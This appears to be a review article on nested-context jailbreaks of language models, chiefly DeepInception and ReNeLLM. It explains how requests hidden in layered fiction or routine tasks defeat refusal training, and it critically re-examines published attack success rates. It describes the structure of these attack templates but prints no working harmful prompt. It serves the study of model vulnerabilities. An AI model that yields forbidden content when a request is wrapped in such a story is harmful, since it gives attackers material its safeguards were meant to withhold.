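# Nested-context attacks on aligned language models: DeepInception and related methods

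## What a nested-context attack is

A nested-context attack is a way to get a language model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker puts the request inside a story, a story told by a character in another story, or an ordinary-looking task such as finishing a half-written text, and the model supplies the forbidden content as part of that story or task. The attacker only needs to be able to send the model text. The best-known example, DeepInception, appeared in November 2023.

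### How a model comes to refuse

A developer first trains a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Nothing at this stage favours refusing requests. The model learns to refuse in later training, when the developer shows it examples of good replies to instructions, including some refusals, and then adjusts it toward the replies that human raters, or a second model standing in for them, prefer when comparing two. Developers also commonly have people attack the model and use the successful attacks in further training. The result is an *aligned model*, which answers most requests helpfully and declines certain harmful ones.

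An aligned model learns to refuse from examples rather than from a written rule, and it is most likely to refuse requests that resemble those examples. How far the refusals extend to other requests has to be tested. A *jailbreak* is an input that falls outside that range, so the model gives content it was supposed to refuse. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the word slightly more broadly, to include getting past an output filter, a separate classifier that checks the response before the user sees it. The two barriers should be distinguished because a prompt that defeats the model's training may still produce text that a filter stops.

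Liao and colleagues also split the typical jailbreak prompt into two parts: the harmful question and a template, a generic text that sets up a role, a scene or a passage to continue. The same template can hold hundreds of different questions, so such attacks take little effort to use. They are also easy to study, because an experimenter can keep the template fixed and change only the question.

Nested-context attacks are black-box attacks. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in a September survey of jailbreaks, call an attack *black-box* when the attacker has no direct access to the model's parameters, output scores or internal states and works only through the interfaces open to outsiders. A *white-box* attacker has that access. GCG, a widely used white-box method from 2023, uses gradients (which show how a small change of input would shift the output) to find a string that makes the model comply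 when added to a request. It therefore needs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Outsiders can reach a closed model only through the developer's service, so their attacks on it have to be black-box. Nested-context attacks can be used on both kinds of model.

### From a direct request to a nested one

As a harmless example, suppose a company tells its chatbot, in its standing instructions, that the code for the back door is "heron" and that it must tell nobody. A user makes a *direct request* for the code, and the chatbot refuses. The user then asks for a short story about a night porter who teaches a new colleague the code. If the porter says "heron", the user has the code, although they appeared to ask only for a story. In a nested version, the user asks for the porter to tell a story of his own, about a lighthouse keeper and an apprentice, and the code appears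 only in that inner story.

If the porter had said "swordfish", the story would read just as well, but the user would have learned nothing. A model can likewise answer a harmful request with a lively scene of a chemist at work that contains no usable chemistry, and whoever scores the experiment has to decide whether that counts as a successful attack.

*DeepInception* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) defines the general problem formally. The attacker has an objectionable target *O* and chooses a prompt *P*. The model, with parameters θ, draws a response from its distribution *p*<sub>θ</sub>(· | *P*), and the attack succeeds if the response contains *O*. A direct request asks for *O* itself. What the paper calls an indirect instruction asks for a piece of fiction with one layer, and a nested instruction asks for fiction with several layers; both present *O* as something the fiction needs. According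 to the paper, the added layers conceal the intention better and let the model refine the content from one layer to the next.

DeepInception uses the labels "direct", "indirect" and "nested" inconsistently. In its later test of which parts of its prompt matter, a fictional scene alone counts as "direct", multiple layers count as "indirect" with or without a chosen scene, and only the complete prompt counts as "nested".

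The frame can also be an ordinary task, which makes the attack *task nesting* rather than *nested fiction*. For example, our user could paste in an unfinished staff handbook with the door code left blank and ask the chatbot to complete the page. The standard example is ReNeLLM, which, according to Mia and colleagues' summary, rewrites a harmful prompt and then nests it in a benign task scenario. CodeAttack, another method in their survey, recasts the request as code to complete, and SequentialBreak hides it in a series of harmless prompts. Task nesting relies on the task looking routine, whereas nested fiction attributes the forbidden words to someone else. Only nested fiction has a natural way to vary depth, since a story can always contain another story.

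### Smuggling, encoding and injection

"Instruction smuggling" has no settled meaning in research on nested-context attacks, though it would be a natural name for them, and "smuggling" already refers to other techniques. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), the report of a large prompt-hacking competition, gives "token smuggling" as another name for payload splitting, in which the attacker cuts the input into pieces and has the model join them. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes "ASCII smuggling", which relies on Unicode characters that a model reads but that applications often do not display. *Making MLLMs Blind* (2026) uses "adversarial smuggling" in its title for attacks on models that moderate images and text.

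Splitting and encoding attacks change the characters of a request so that a filter looking for a forbidden word can't find it whole or can't read it. A nested-context attack can leave the request in plain English and change only the situation around it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) bases a definition on this difference. It calls a jailbreak *semantic* if the prompt is fluent text with ordinary perplexity (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text) and contains no short passage whose removal would make the attack fail. By contrast, about 90% of the strings that GCG finds have a perplexity above 1,000, and changing a tenth of their characters brings the success rate below 1%. Nested fiction clearly meets the first condition but fits the second less well. In many such prompts, the harmful request is a short phrase in a reusable frame, and deleting that phrase would leave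 a harmless writing exercise.

Some methods fall on the border between nested-context attacks and encoding attacks. *The TIP of the Iceberg* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) describes an attack that embeds a small puzzle in the prompt, such as a cipher, a riddle or a program to run, and the model produces the prohibited wording itself by solving it. This hides a request inside a routine task, but it also encodes the request. ReNeLLM's rewriting step brings it slightly closer to encoding attacks as well.

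Prompt injection should be distinguished from nested-context attacks. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) divides it by where the hostile text comes from. In direct injection, the user types it. In indirect injection, it comes from outside material, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while doing a job for an innocent user. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt injection, describes the weakness in the indirect case as the "weak separation between authorized instructions and untrusted text". If an assistant summarising a document obeys a line in it about forwarding the meeting notes, it does nothing its safety training forbids, but it follows an instruction from someone who had no authority to give it.

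Writers do not keep to this distinction. *The Promptware Kill Chain* calls the boundary between injection and jailbreaking "often ill-defined", and *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) classifies persona changes and hypothetical framing as direct injection, though most jailbreak researchers would call them jailbreaks. Mia and colleagues offer the clearest solution. They treat the route by which an attack enters and the goal it serves as separate questions, and count an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy. Under that scheme, a nested-context attack normally enters through the user's own message and aims to elicit forbidden content. If the same nested story were planted in a web page, it would be both an injection and a jailbreak. The door code is also a marginal case, because the secret belongs to the company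 and ordinary safety training does not cover it.

### Where the methods came from

Role-play prompts are about as old as public chatbots with refusal training. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, users shared prompts that told it to play a persona free of its usual rules, most famously "Do Anything Now", or DAN. JailbreakHub, a collection that Mia and colleagues include in their survey, contains real-world prompts of this sort gathered between December 2022 and December 2023. Their techniques include role-play, claims of special privilege, deception and simulated environments. These prompts have a single frame and often include an explicit argument that the rules do not apply, whereas a nested story need not mention the rules.

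By autumn 2023 researchers were turning the folk practice into methods. In October, *Prompt Packer* (2023) hid harmful prompts inside instructions with harmless intentions. It automated the disguise in two versions, one that looks like a talking task and one that looks like a writing task. DeepInception and ReNeLLM followed in November. Li and colleagues based DeepInception on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter persuaded participants, step by step, to give what they believed were painful shocks. Their method needed neither training nor a second model to write the prompt. Surveys often date DeepInception and ReNeLLM to 2024, the year they were formally published.

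Later papers classify nested-context attacks in different ways. Liao and colleagues list DeepInception among "manual" jailbreaks, which they describe as laborious and in need of constant refinement. That description seems wrong for a method whose main advantage is that it uses one fixed frame for any request. Mia and colleagues sort 116 distinct attacks first by the access they require and then by the part of the system they target: the user's channel, planning, tools, memory or other agents. They class DeepInception and ReNeLLM as black-box, single-turn attacks through the user's channel, along with ciphers, translation into other languages and words drawn in ASCII art. This scheme suits its purpose of mapping the weak points of AI agents, but it does not distinguish attacks that place a request inside a story from attacks that encode it.

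For that the better tool is the scheme of Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, a system that turns published jailbreak papers into running code. They give every attack two labels. The *carrier* is how the attack packages the harmful intent, and it has five classes:

| Carrier | How the attack packages the request |
|---|---|
| Linguistic reframing | Paraphrase, or a change of tense, person or voice |
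| Contextual wrapper | A scenario, narrative, role or document to analyse |
| Formal wrapper | Code, a query, an equation or a structured document |
| Obfuscation and reconstruction | Encoding or masking that the model must undo |
| Multi-strategy pool | Several disguises, which the attack selects or combines |

DeepInception and ReNeLLM are contextual wrappers, as are eleven of the thirty attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt. The class also includes attacks that don't use nesting, such as PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting a prompt until the target complies. *Breaking the Assumptions* instead groups PAIR with GCG as a token-level attack. Some task nesting falls outside the class, because a request hidden in code completion looks more like a formal wrapper.

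The other label is the *search* strategy, which differs between the two founding methods. DeepInception is single-pass, so it builds one prompt and sends it. ReNeLLM samples, producing many variants and stopping when one works.

### How researchers count successes

Most experiments report an *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of test requests for which at least one response counts as a successful jailbreak. A *judge* decides which responses count. It may be a rule that checks for phrases of refusal, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. Mia and colleagues use a language model to judge whether the response meaningfully assists the harmful request with actionable steps, code or specific methods. The "swordfish" story fails that test, but it would pass under a rule that counts any response without an apology as a success. Judges disagree often enough to change published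 results substantially.

The *response budget*, the number of responses an attack may collect for each request before scoring, matters as much. An attack that works one time in five has an ASR of about 20% with a single try per request. With ten independent tries, its ASR is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Single-pass and sampling attacks are therefore hard to compare unless the experimenter fixes the budget. Some reported percentages are not ASRs. Li and colleagues report a harmfulness score, the average of a judge's ratings from 1 to 5, but Liao and colleagues list it as a "jailbreak success rate".

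The test requests usually come from AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests published in 2023 alongside GCG. Many are near-duplicates, so a frame that happens to work on one gets counted as a success several times. Li and colleagues follow the common practice of removing repeats, and a subset of 50 requests has become the usual test set. Mia and colleagues also use 50, but they take the first 50 on the list, which may not be the same ones. With a sample this small, each request is worth two percentage points, and a measured rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points in each direction.

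## The DeepInception experiments

DeepInception is a prompt template. The attacker fills in a setting, the number of characters, the number of layers and the characters' goal, which is the harmful request. The completed prompt contains instructions to write a scene in which each character invents another scene, whose new characters do the same, until the story reaches the chosen number of layers. The characters must add something toward the goal at every layer, and the model must summarise their ideas at the end.

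If the goal were to bake a loaf of bread, a baker in the outer story might name a flour, a baker in the story she tells might suggest an oven temperature, and the summary would read much like an ordinary recipe. The summary also makes the attack easier to score, because it gathers advice that is otherwise scattered over pages of dialogue. A story with no real advice is easier to spot too, since its summary will also be vague.

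### The test and its scale

Li and colleagues sent 50 requests from AdvBench to three open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters each (Falcon, Vicuna and Llama-2) and to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also tested GPT-4o. They left each model's sampling settings and system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message) at their defaults.

GPT-4o came out in 2024 and the other models in 2023, and their developers have since replaced them several times. The figures in this section record how models of that period behaved and are no guide to how a current model would respond to the same prompt.

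For the main comparison, GPT-4 acted as the judge. It rated each response from 1, for a refusal, to 5, for a fully harmful answer. The harmfulness score *H* is the average rating *r* as a percentage of the maximum:

*H* = 100% × *r* / 5

A refusal earns 1 point out of 5, so scores range from 20% for a model that refuses everything to 100% for one that answers everything in full. GPT-4 scored 41.6% under DeepInception, an average rating of 2.08. That is (41.6 − 20) / 80, or 27% of the way from the lowest possible score to the highest.

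An average harmfulness score can't be converted into an attack success rate. An average of 2.08 could mean that GPT-4 gave a fully harmful answer to about 27% of the requests and refused the rest, or that nearly every response earned a 2. The success rate could be anywhere from zero to about 27% if only a rating of 5 counts as a success, and from about 27% to 100% if every rating above 1 counts.

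The margin of error on a harmfulness score depends on how much the ratings vary, and with 50 responses it is at most about 11 points in either direction.

### The main results

| Model | DeepInception | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 69.6% | 26.0% |
| Vicuna | 71.2% | 49.2% |
| Llama-2 | 42.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.6% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4 | 41.6% | 18.8% |

GPT-4o scored 46.4% under DeepInception, a third of the way from floor to ceiling.

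DeepInception beat PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, by more than 20 points on all five models in the table. Those gaps are too large to be sampling noise. Li and colleagues therefore have decent evidence for the modest claim that in 2023 one fixed prompt could draw more harmful text out of these models than the more laborious PAIR, at least as they ran PAIR.

The same story scored 28 points higher on Vicuna than on Llama-2. Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama-2 that did not go through the safety training Meta gave its own chat version, so the gap suggests that safety training already carried over to nested stories to some extent.

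PAIR's scores of 18.8% on both Llama-2 and GPT-4 are impossible, because ratings from 1 to 5 can't average below 20% of the maximum. Fifty responses can score at most 250 points, and 18.8% of 250 is 47. The total would be 47 if 47 refusals were rated 1 and three missing ratings were counted as zeros, but this is only a guess at what happened. The error probably doesn't matter for the comparison, since PAIR clearly got almost nothing from either model.

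A separate test covered two of Anthropic's models from early 2024, again with GPT-4 as the judge. DeepInception scored 39.6% on the smaller model, Claude 3 Haiku, and 22.0% on Claude 3 Sonnet. PAIR and CipherChat, an attack that writes the request in a cipher, scored 20.0% on both, so the models seem to have refused every time. Li and colleagues conclude that DeepInception "is still effective under Claude's safeguards". That is fair for Haiku, but Sonnet's 22.0% is only five rating points more than 50 refusals would receive. One fully harmful response and one slightly bad one would account for the difference. PAIR also had only five rounds of rewriting in this test, which is few for a method introduced in a paper with "twenty queries" in its title.

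### What human raters found

Li and colleagues also had people rate responses to the AdvBench requests from 0 to 5. A refusal scored 0, so no minimum score had to be subtracted. The paper calls the result a "jailbreak success rate", but it looks like another average, because every attack's score is a multiple of 0.4%. That is one point out of the 250 available when 50 responses are each rated out of 5.

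The next table compares the two kinds of rating. The middle column gives GPT-4's ratings as a share of the range from the lowest possible rating to the highest, so a model that refused everything scores zero in both columns.

| Model | Rated by GPT-4, floor removed | Rated by people |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 62.0% | 37.6% |
| Vicuna | 64.0% | 48.8% |
| Llama-2 | 28.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.5% | 23.2% |
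| GPT-4 | 27.0% | 11.2% |

Human raters gave lower ratings than GPT-4 did for four of the five models, and their rating for GPT-4 itself was less than half of GPT-4's own. The ranking also changed, with GPT-3.5 looking more vulnerable than Llama-2 in GPT-4's ratings but less vulnerable in the human ones. The comparison is rough because the levels on the two scales are worded differently and the human raters may not have rated the same responses as GPT-4 did.

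The two scales also explain why Falcon scores 69.6% in one of the paper's tables and 37.6% in another, for what looks like the same attack on the same requests. The lower figure comes from the human raters, but the table's caption does not mention them. Quoting a DeepInception score accurately therefore requires checking which scale it uses.

The human scale also has problems. The paper gives an example for each level. The level 2 example responds to a request for a message encouraging self-harm by telling the reader that they matter and urging them to keep going, yet it earns 40% of the maximum score. The level 3 example is a complete fake news report of the kind requested, so a model that fully complies may still score no more than 60%. The raters were scoring how alarming a text was, which only partly reflects whether the attack worked.

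Still, the human ratings may be the better evidence, partly for a reason that Li and colleagues give in an appendix, where they argue against using language models to score jailbreaks. They show three cases in which PAIR, guided by a GPT-3.5 judge, ended with a useless response. One model repeated the request, and two others declined to help. Li and colleagues suggest that models vulnerable to jailbreaks may be unfit to judge them. GPT-4 was vulnerable to DeepInception and was also the judge in the main comparison.

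The human raters scored a wider set of rival attacks, too:

| Attack | Falcon | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 37.6% | 48.8% | 36.4% | 23.2% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 21.2% | 24.4% | 8.4% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| AutoDAN | 18.4% | 66.4% | 6.4% | – | – |
| GCG | 20.0% | 8.4% | – | – | – |
| Prefix injection | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

AutoDAN evolves a jailbreak text over many generations, keeping the variants that work best. It is a white-box method, so it has no scores for the closed models. AutoDAN clearly beat DeepInception on Vicuna, but DeepInception scored highest on the other four models. The DeepInception paper states that its method was highest across the open and closed models, then acknowledges the Vicuna result a few sentences later.

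GCG was at a disadvantage on Falcon and Vicuna because Li and colleagues tuned its strings on Llama-2, and transferring strings to other models is harder than attacking the model they were tuned on. Prefix injection, which tries to make the model start its reply as if it had already agreed, scored zero on every model. Every other attack had some success on Falcon and Vicuna, the two weakest models, so the prefix injection baseline may not have been a fair version of the attack.

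### A second benchmark and AutoInception

The AdvBench results did not carry over to a second benchmark of harmful requests. The plain DeepInception prompt scored between 21.6% and 22.8% there, on a scale that runs from 20% to 100%, so most responses must have been refusals or close to it. PAP, in which another model rewrites the request using persuasion techniques, scored higher.

The attack recovered only in a multi-turn version called AutoInception, which uses a second model as the attacker. This version scored 57.4% on GPT-4o, equivalent to an average rating of 2.87, which is nearly halfway up the scale.

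These results weaken the case for the original method more than one would expect from the main table. DeepInception was attractive because it needed no second model, but on the second benchmark the single prompt barely worked, and the version that did work needed a second model. We also can't tell how much of the 57.4% comes from the nested story, because AutoInception also has several turns to press the target and can react to its replies. PAIR has those advantages without having to nest stories. To isolate the effect of nesting, an experimenter would have to give the same attacking model the same number of turns and forbid it to nest.

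It is also unclear why the plain prompt did so much worse. The new requests may have been harder to answer inside a story, or the closed models may have changed between the two tests, as they often do without notice. Either explanation would make the AdvBench scores a poor predictor of results in other settings.

### Does the jailbreak last?

In the abstract, Li and colleagues claim a "continuous jailbreak in subsequent interactions", and they describe the model as losing itself in the story. This is a much stronger claim than that a story can extract one harmful answer. If it were right, a single nested story would switch off a model's refusals for the rest of the conversation, and the user could then ask directly for whatever they wanted.

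To test it, they first ran the attack and then, in the same conversation, sent direct harmful requests on other subjects with no story around them. The first three columns of figures below are harmfulness scores from GPT-4, and the last is from the human raters.

| Model | First attack | Two later requests | Five later requests | Two later requests, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 69.6% | 70.9% | 73.4% | 66.8% |
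| Vicuna | 71.2% | 50.9% | 45.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama-2 | 42.8% | 27.6% | 28.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.6% | 31.9% | 31.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 41.6% | 27.2% | 28.3% | 0.0% |

On four of the five models, the later requests scored well below the first attack. GPT-4's score fell from 41.6% to 27.2%, which is only 9% of the way from the lowest possible score to the highest. The human ratings contradict the claim outright for Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because raters found nothing harmful in these models' later responses, whether there were two later requests or five.

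Falcon is the exception, and Li and colleagues take its high scores as evidence that the story made it drop its safeguards. The table has no results for the same direct requests in a fresh conversation, which would test this claim, so the closest comparison is with direct requests sent after PAIR. By GPT-4's ratings, PAIR itself hardly worked on Falcon (26.0%), but the direct requests that followed scored 56.9% and then 65.1%, which suggests that Falcon would have answered many direct requests anyway. The human ratings suggest otherwise, with 20.5% for two direct requests after PAIR and 66.8% after DeepInception. The story may therefore have had a lasting effect on Falcon, but the two kinds of rating give very different estimates of its size.

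Vicuna shows a smaller version of the same pattern. GPT-4 scored later requests to Vicuna at 43.3% and 40.2% after PAIR, only a few points lower than after DeepInception, so most of the jailbreak's remaining effect seems to have had little to do with nesting.

The GPT-4 ratings also contain four zeros, for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 after PAIR, although the scale's minimum is 20%. The same four cells are zero in the table of human ratings, where zero is possible, so someone may have copied them from there. Either way, the comparison with PAIR is unusable for both closed models.

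A related experiment gave more support to a weaker version of the claim. Li and colleagues asked up to three general follow-up questions on the subject of the original story, and did not include Llama-2.

| Model | First attack | One follow-up | Two follow-ups | Three follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 16.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% | 37.3% |
| Vicuna | 28.0% | 44.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.0% | 36.0% | 42.0% | 50.7% |
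| GPT-4 | 16.0% | 36.0% | 40.0% | 42.7% |

All four models gave more harmful answers once the conversation continued. Most of the increase came with the first follow-up, though GPT-3.5's kept rising after that. This is consistent with a model often adding detail to a story it has already written when asked, but still refusing new requests made without the story. Follow-ups would therefore help someone who wanted one specific piece of information, but usually not someone trying to get the model to answer harmful requests in general.

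This second table uses a very small subset of the requests. All the first-attack and one-follow-up scores are multiples of 4%, which is what five requests would produce if each response could earn 5 points. The individual percentages therefore mean little, but the improvement is probably real because it is large and appears on every model.

### Which parts of the prompt matter

Li and colleagues tested which parts of the prompt contribute to its effect. On Falcon and Vicuna, they compared a version with a fictional scene but no extra layers, a version with layers but no variation in the scene, and a version with both, which did best. In a broader comparison, they started with the plain request and built up to the complete prompt, collecting three responses per request to reduce noise. Requests with no layers did worst, and the complete prompt did best.

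This is the paper's most direct evidence that nesting itself has an effect, but it is not proof, because adding layers also makes the prompt longer and the task more complicated. It also changes what the model has to produce, since a story with more layers and characters has more places where someone can suggest a step. A long, elaborate task with no story would have been a useful control. The complete prompt also contains instructions besides the scene and the layers, including the summary. When it outperforms a version with both scene and layers, the improvement must come from something else in the prompt.

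Adding more characters to the story made the attack more effective, up to a point. The story's setting also mattered, and different models were vulnerable to different settings. Li and colleagues conjecture that this difference comes from the text each model saw in training. Average success rates also varied with the topic of the request, from about 20% to 60%.

The effect of depth depended on the model. Going from one layer to several generally raised the score, but with too many layers a model's output could drift from the story and the characters' task. This showed most clearly in the small Falcon, whose scores moved between 12% and 24% with no steady trend and were lowest for the deepest story. Vicuna's scores rose at first and then stayed level. A much larger Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, gave more harmful answers with the deepest story than with the shallowest.

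Li and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning ability. The small Falcon solved 4.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, while the large one solved 45.9%. On this view, a weak model is protected by its inability to follow the instructions, and a more capable one lacks that protection. The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, though it is plausible and would be worrying if it held generally, since models have become far more capable since then. The experimenters raised the large Falcon's response limit sixteenfold so that it could finish its stories. A model with room to finish will reach the later layers and the summary, where most of the usable content would be. Longer responses could therefore explain part of the difference between the models, and these tests again appear to rest on a handful of requests.

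The main results don't follow the same pattern either. GPT-4 was by far the best reasoner among the five models in the main table, yet it scored lowest under both kinds of rating. Better reasoning may make it easier to carry out a nested task, but GPT-4 had also had more safety training than Falcon or Vicuna, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

### Single conversations with o1 and with images

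Some of the paper's wider claims are based on individual conversations. Its only evidence about OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, is one successful example. This shows that a jailbreak was possible, but not how often the prompt would work or how many attempts came before.

Li and colleagues also tested the attack with images on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts them. They showed it a picture of a weapon and asked for help building it. GPT-4V refused when they asked directly, even when they disguised the weapon as a framed photograph. When they used the nested story, it often went along, but its answers did not always contain harmful information. In one conversation, the characters decided to build a harmless decoy from environmentally friendly materials. In another, the model's list of necessary resources included costumes, lighting and rehearsal space,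 as if for a real play. Li and colleagues acknowledge that for a picture of a gun, GPT-4V accepted the story but produced nothing objectionable.

A conversation with GPT-4o shows how convincing such a result can look. The characters had to work out the coordinates of a building from an image. They proposed slightly different numbers in each layer, and in the final discussion they agreed on one pair as the true location. That point is within a few metres of the coordinates that reference works commonly give for San Francisco as a whole. GPT-4o may have recognised the city, but the agreement among its characters is not evidence that it had found the building.

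## Experiments with requests hidden in tasks and generated stories

Li and colleagues wrote one story frame by hand and used it for every request. In other experiments, a model writes some or all of a new disguise for each request. This automation lets researchers test hundreds of requests with little effort. But the finished prompt then differs from the direct request in several ways at once, so it is harder to tell which difference defeated the target model's training.

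### How ReNeLLM works

Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, introduced the task-nesting attack ReNeLLM, which runs in a loop. GPT-3.5 first rewords the request without changing its meaning, then checks that the new version is still a harmful request. The program puts it into one of three routine tasks, each with a blank to fill in, and sends the task to the target model. GPT-3.5 then judges the response. If the response is harmful, the loop ends. If not, the program rewords the original request differently and tries again, up to 20 times. If every attempt fails, it keeps the last prompt. In the door-code example, the program would keep rephrasing the missing entry in the staff handbook until the chatbot filled it in or the program reached its limit.

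Ding and colleagues ran this search only on Anthropic's Claude-2, then sent the resulting prompts to the other models. The "one prompt" column below therefore measures different things in different rows. Claude-2's figure follows a search of up to 20 attempts on that model. Every other figure is a transfer result, in which a model gets one try at a prompt selected using Claude-2's answers.

The test used all 520 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the final judge. In the last column, an attack counts as a success if at least one of the six prompts works.

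| Model | One prompt | Best of six |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 86.9% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 58.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude-1 | 90.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude-2 | 69.6% | 97.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.2% | 95.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 50.1% | 94.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.8% | 98.5% |

Direct requests succeeded less than 2% of the time on every model, so disguising them greatly increased the success rate. The best-of-six figures are less informative because they are based on more responses.

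As instructed, GPT-4 judged whether each response contained anything negative, dangerous, unethical, illegal or harmful, but not whether it answered the request. A list of vague or mistaken steps toward a crime could count as a success, so the share of responses that would have helped someone is probably lower than the table's figures.

Claude-2's 69.6% is lower than one might expect after a search aimed at that model. Most searches ended within three attempts with a response that GPT-3.5 judged harmful. The remaining 30% must be a mix of failed searches and responses on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 disagreed, but the published figures don't separate the two.

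Llama-2-70B did almost 12 points worse than the 7B model, despite having ten times as many parameters. That gap is larger than sampling error would explain with 520 requests. Meta trained the Llama-2 chat models in much the same way, so comparing them is a cleaner test of size than comparing Falcon with GPT-4. The result gives some support to Li and colleagues' conjecture that a more capable model is better at carrying out a nested task and so more exposed to one. However, the 13B model scored about the same as the 7B, so only the 70B result supports the trend.

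Requests involving physical harm had the lowest success rate on all seven models. On GPT-4 the rate was 41.0% with one prompt and 82.1% with six, compared with 65.8% and 100% for malware. There were only 39 physical-harm requests, but the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance because it held on every model.

ReNeLLM also outscored the rival attacks. PAIR reached 33.3% on GPT-4 and 5.8% on Claude-2. GCG almost never succeeded on the closed models, but Ding and colleagues had tuned its strings on Llama-2-7B, so that model allows a fairer comparison. ReNeLLM's lead there was much smaller, at 51.2% to GCG's 40.6%, but its prompts had been selected on Claude-2 rather than on Llama-2-7B.

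### What nesting adds by itself

The main results don't show the effect of nesting alone, because ReNeLLM both rewords and nests each request. Ding and colleagues therefore tested the parts separately, using two of their rewording methods and one of their three tasks, code completion. For tests with a single rewording, the table below gives the better of the two results.

| Model | Rewording alone | Nesting alone | Nesting and one rewording | Full method |
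|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0% | 95.4% | 92.7% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 14.8% | 37.5% | 58.9% |
| Claude-1 | 0.2% | 62.3% | 85.2% | 90.0% |
| Claude-2 | 1.5% | 11.4% | 26.9% | 69.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.2% | 0.6% | 22.7% | 51.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% | 50.1% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 19.6% | 62.8% |

Nesting alone was enough to defeat GPT-3.5, and rewording the request as well made the attack less effective, perhaps because it obscured what the model was supposed to write. On the Llama-2 models, nesting or rewording alone achieved almost nothing, but the two together succeeded on about a fifth of requests. Perhaps Llama-2 could recognise a plainly worded request inside a task and a reworded request outside one, but often missed a request that was both reworded and nested.

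The last column is harder to interpret because the full method can apply several rewordings at once, uses two more tasks, and keeps searching until a prompt works on Claude-2. Any of these could explain the rise on Claude-2 from 26.9% to 69.6%, and repeated searching is an obvious candidate. But Llama-2-7B's rate also more than doubled, even though the search didn't use that model. Either prompts that get past Claude-2 tend to get past other models too, or the wider mix of disguises is more effective. Running the full mix without the search would distinguish these explanations.

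*Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) later compared framing and rewording on a larger scale. The researchers applied twelve simple disguises to the same 520 requests, first one at a time and then in every ordered pair, and tested them on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model. They avoided models with stricter safeguards, which might have blocked the weaker disguises so uniformly that no differences showed.

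A fictional scenario was by far the most effective single disguise, succeeding on 69.9% of requests to GPT-3.5, 63.1% to DeepSeek and 46.6% to GPT-4 Turbo. Paraphrasing succeeded on less than 3% of requests to each model. These results are consistent with Ding and colleagues' conclusion that changing the setting of a request is much more effective than changing its wording.

The two studies seem to differ more on task nesting. The closest equivalent in Bugnot and colleagues' set, asking the model to complete a sentence, reached 15.5% on GPT-3.5, whereas ReNeLLM's code-completion task reached 95.4%. Bugnot and colleagues judged responses more strictly, requiring them to be unsafe and also fulfil the original request. Completing a sentence also gives the model much less to do than filling gaps in a program. Methods that hide a request in a task evidently vary widely in strength.

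Combining disguises rarely helped. Depending on the model, only 5% to 14% of the 132 pairs worked better than either disguise alone, and no pair did so on all three models. Most pairs that included fiction did worse than fiction alone. By contrast, Ding and colleagues found large gains from combining rewording with nesting, but the procedures were different. Bugnot and colleagues had a model apply both disguises, and the second rewrite often erased the first. ReNeLLM places its reworded request in a fixed task, so both changes remain.

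### A model trained to write the story

*Jailbreak Mimicry* (Ntais, October 2025) removed the loop by training a small model, with 7 billion parameters, to turn a harmful request into a narrative frame in a single attempt. The frame is typically a creative or professional task, such as writing a film scene or designing part of a game. Most frames have one layer, so they are closer to Li and colleagues' "indirect" prompts than to stories within stories.

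The main target was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Ntais used 320 AdvBench requests to prepare the training examples and kept the other 200 for the test. Ntais then tested three more models on the same 200 prompts.

| Model | Successes out of 200 | ASR | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 162 | 81.0% | 75.0–85.8% |
| Llama 3 | 159 | 79.5% | 73.2–84.7% |
| GPT-4 | 133 | 66.5% | 59.7–72.7% |
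| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66 | 33.0% | 26.9–39.8% |

Direct requests succeeded 1.5% of the time, compared with 12.0% for frames from a model without the special training and 45.2% for human-written attacks from earlier work. The 45.2% figure can't be a share of 200 requests, because that would require 90.4 successes. It may be an average over several attacks, but the comparison with human writers is rough either way. Ntais also describes the result as a 54-fold improvement over direct requests, a ratio based on three successful direct requests. With two successes it would have been 81-fold, and with four about 40-fold.

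The training examples included only frames that had worked on GPT-OSS-20B, so the other three rows show how well the learned style transfers. It transferred almost perfectly to Llama 3, fairly well to GPT-4 and much less well to Gemini. Ntais reports no direct-request baseline for these three models, so we don't know exactly how much the frames added.

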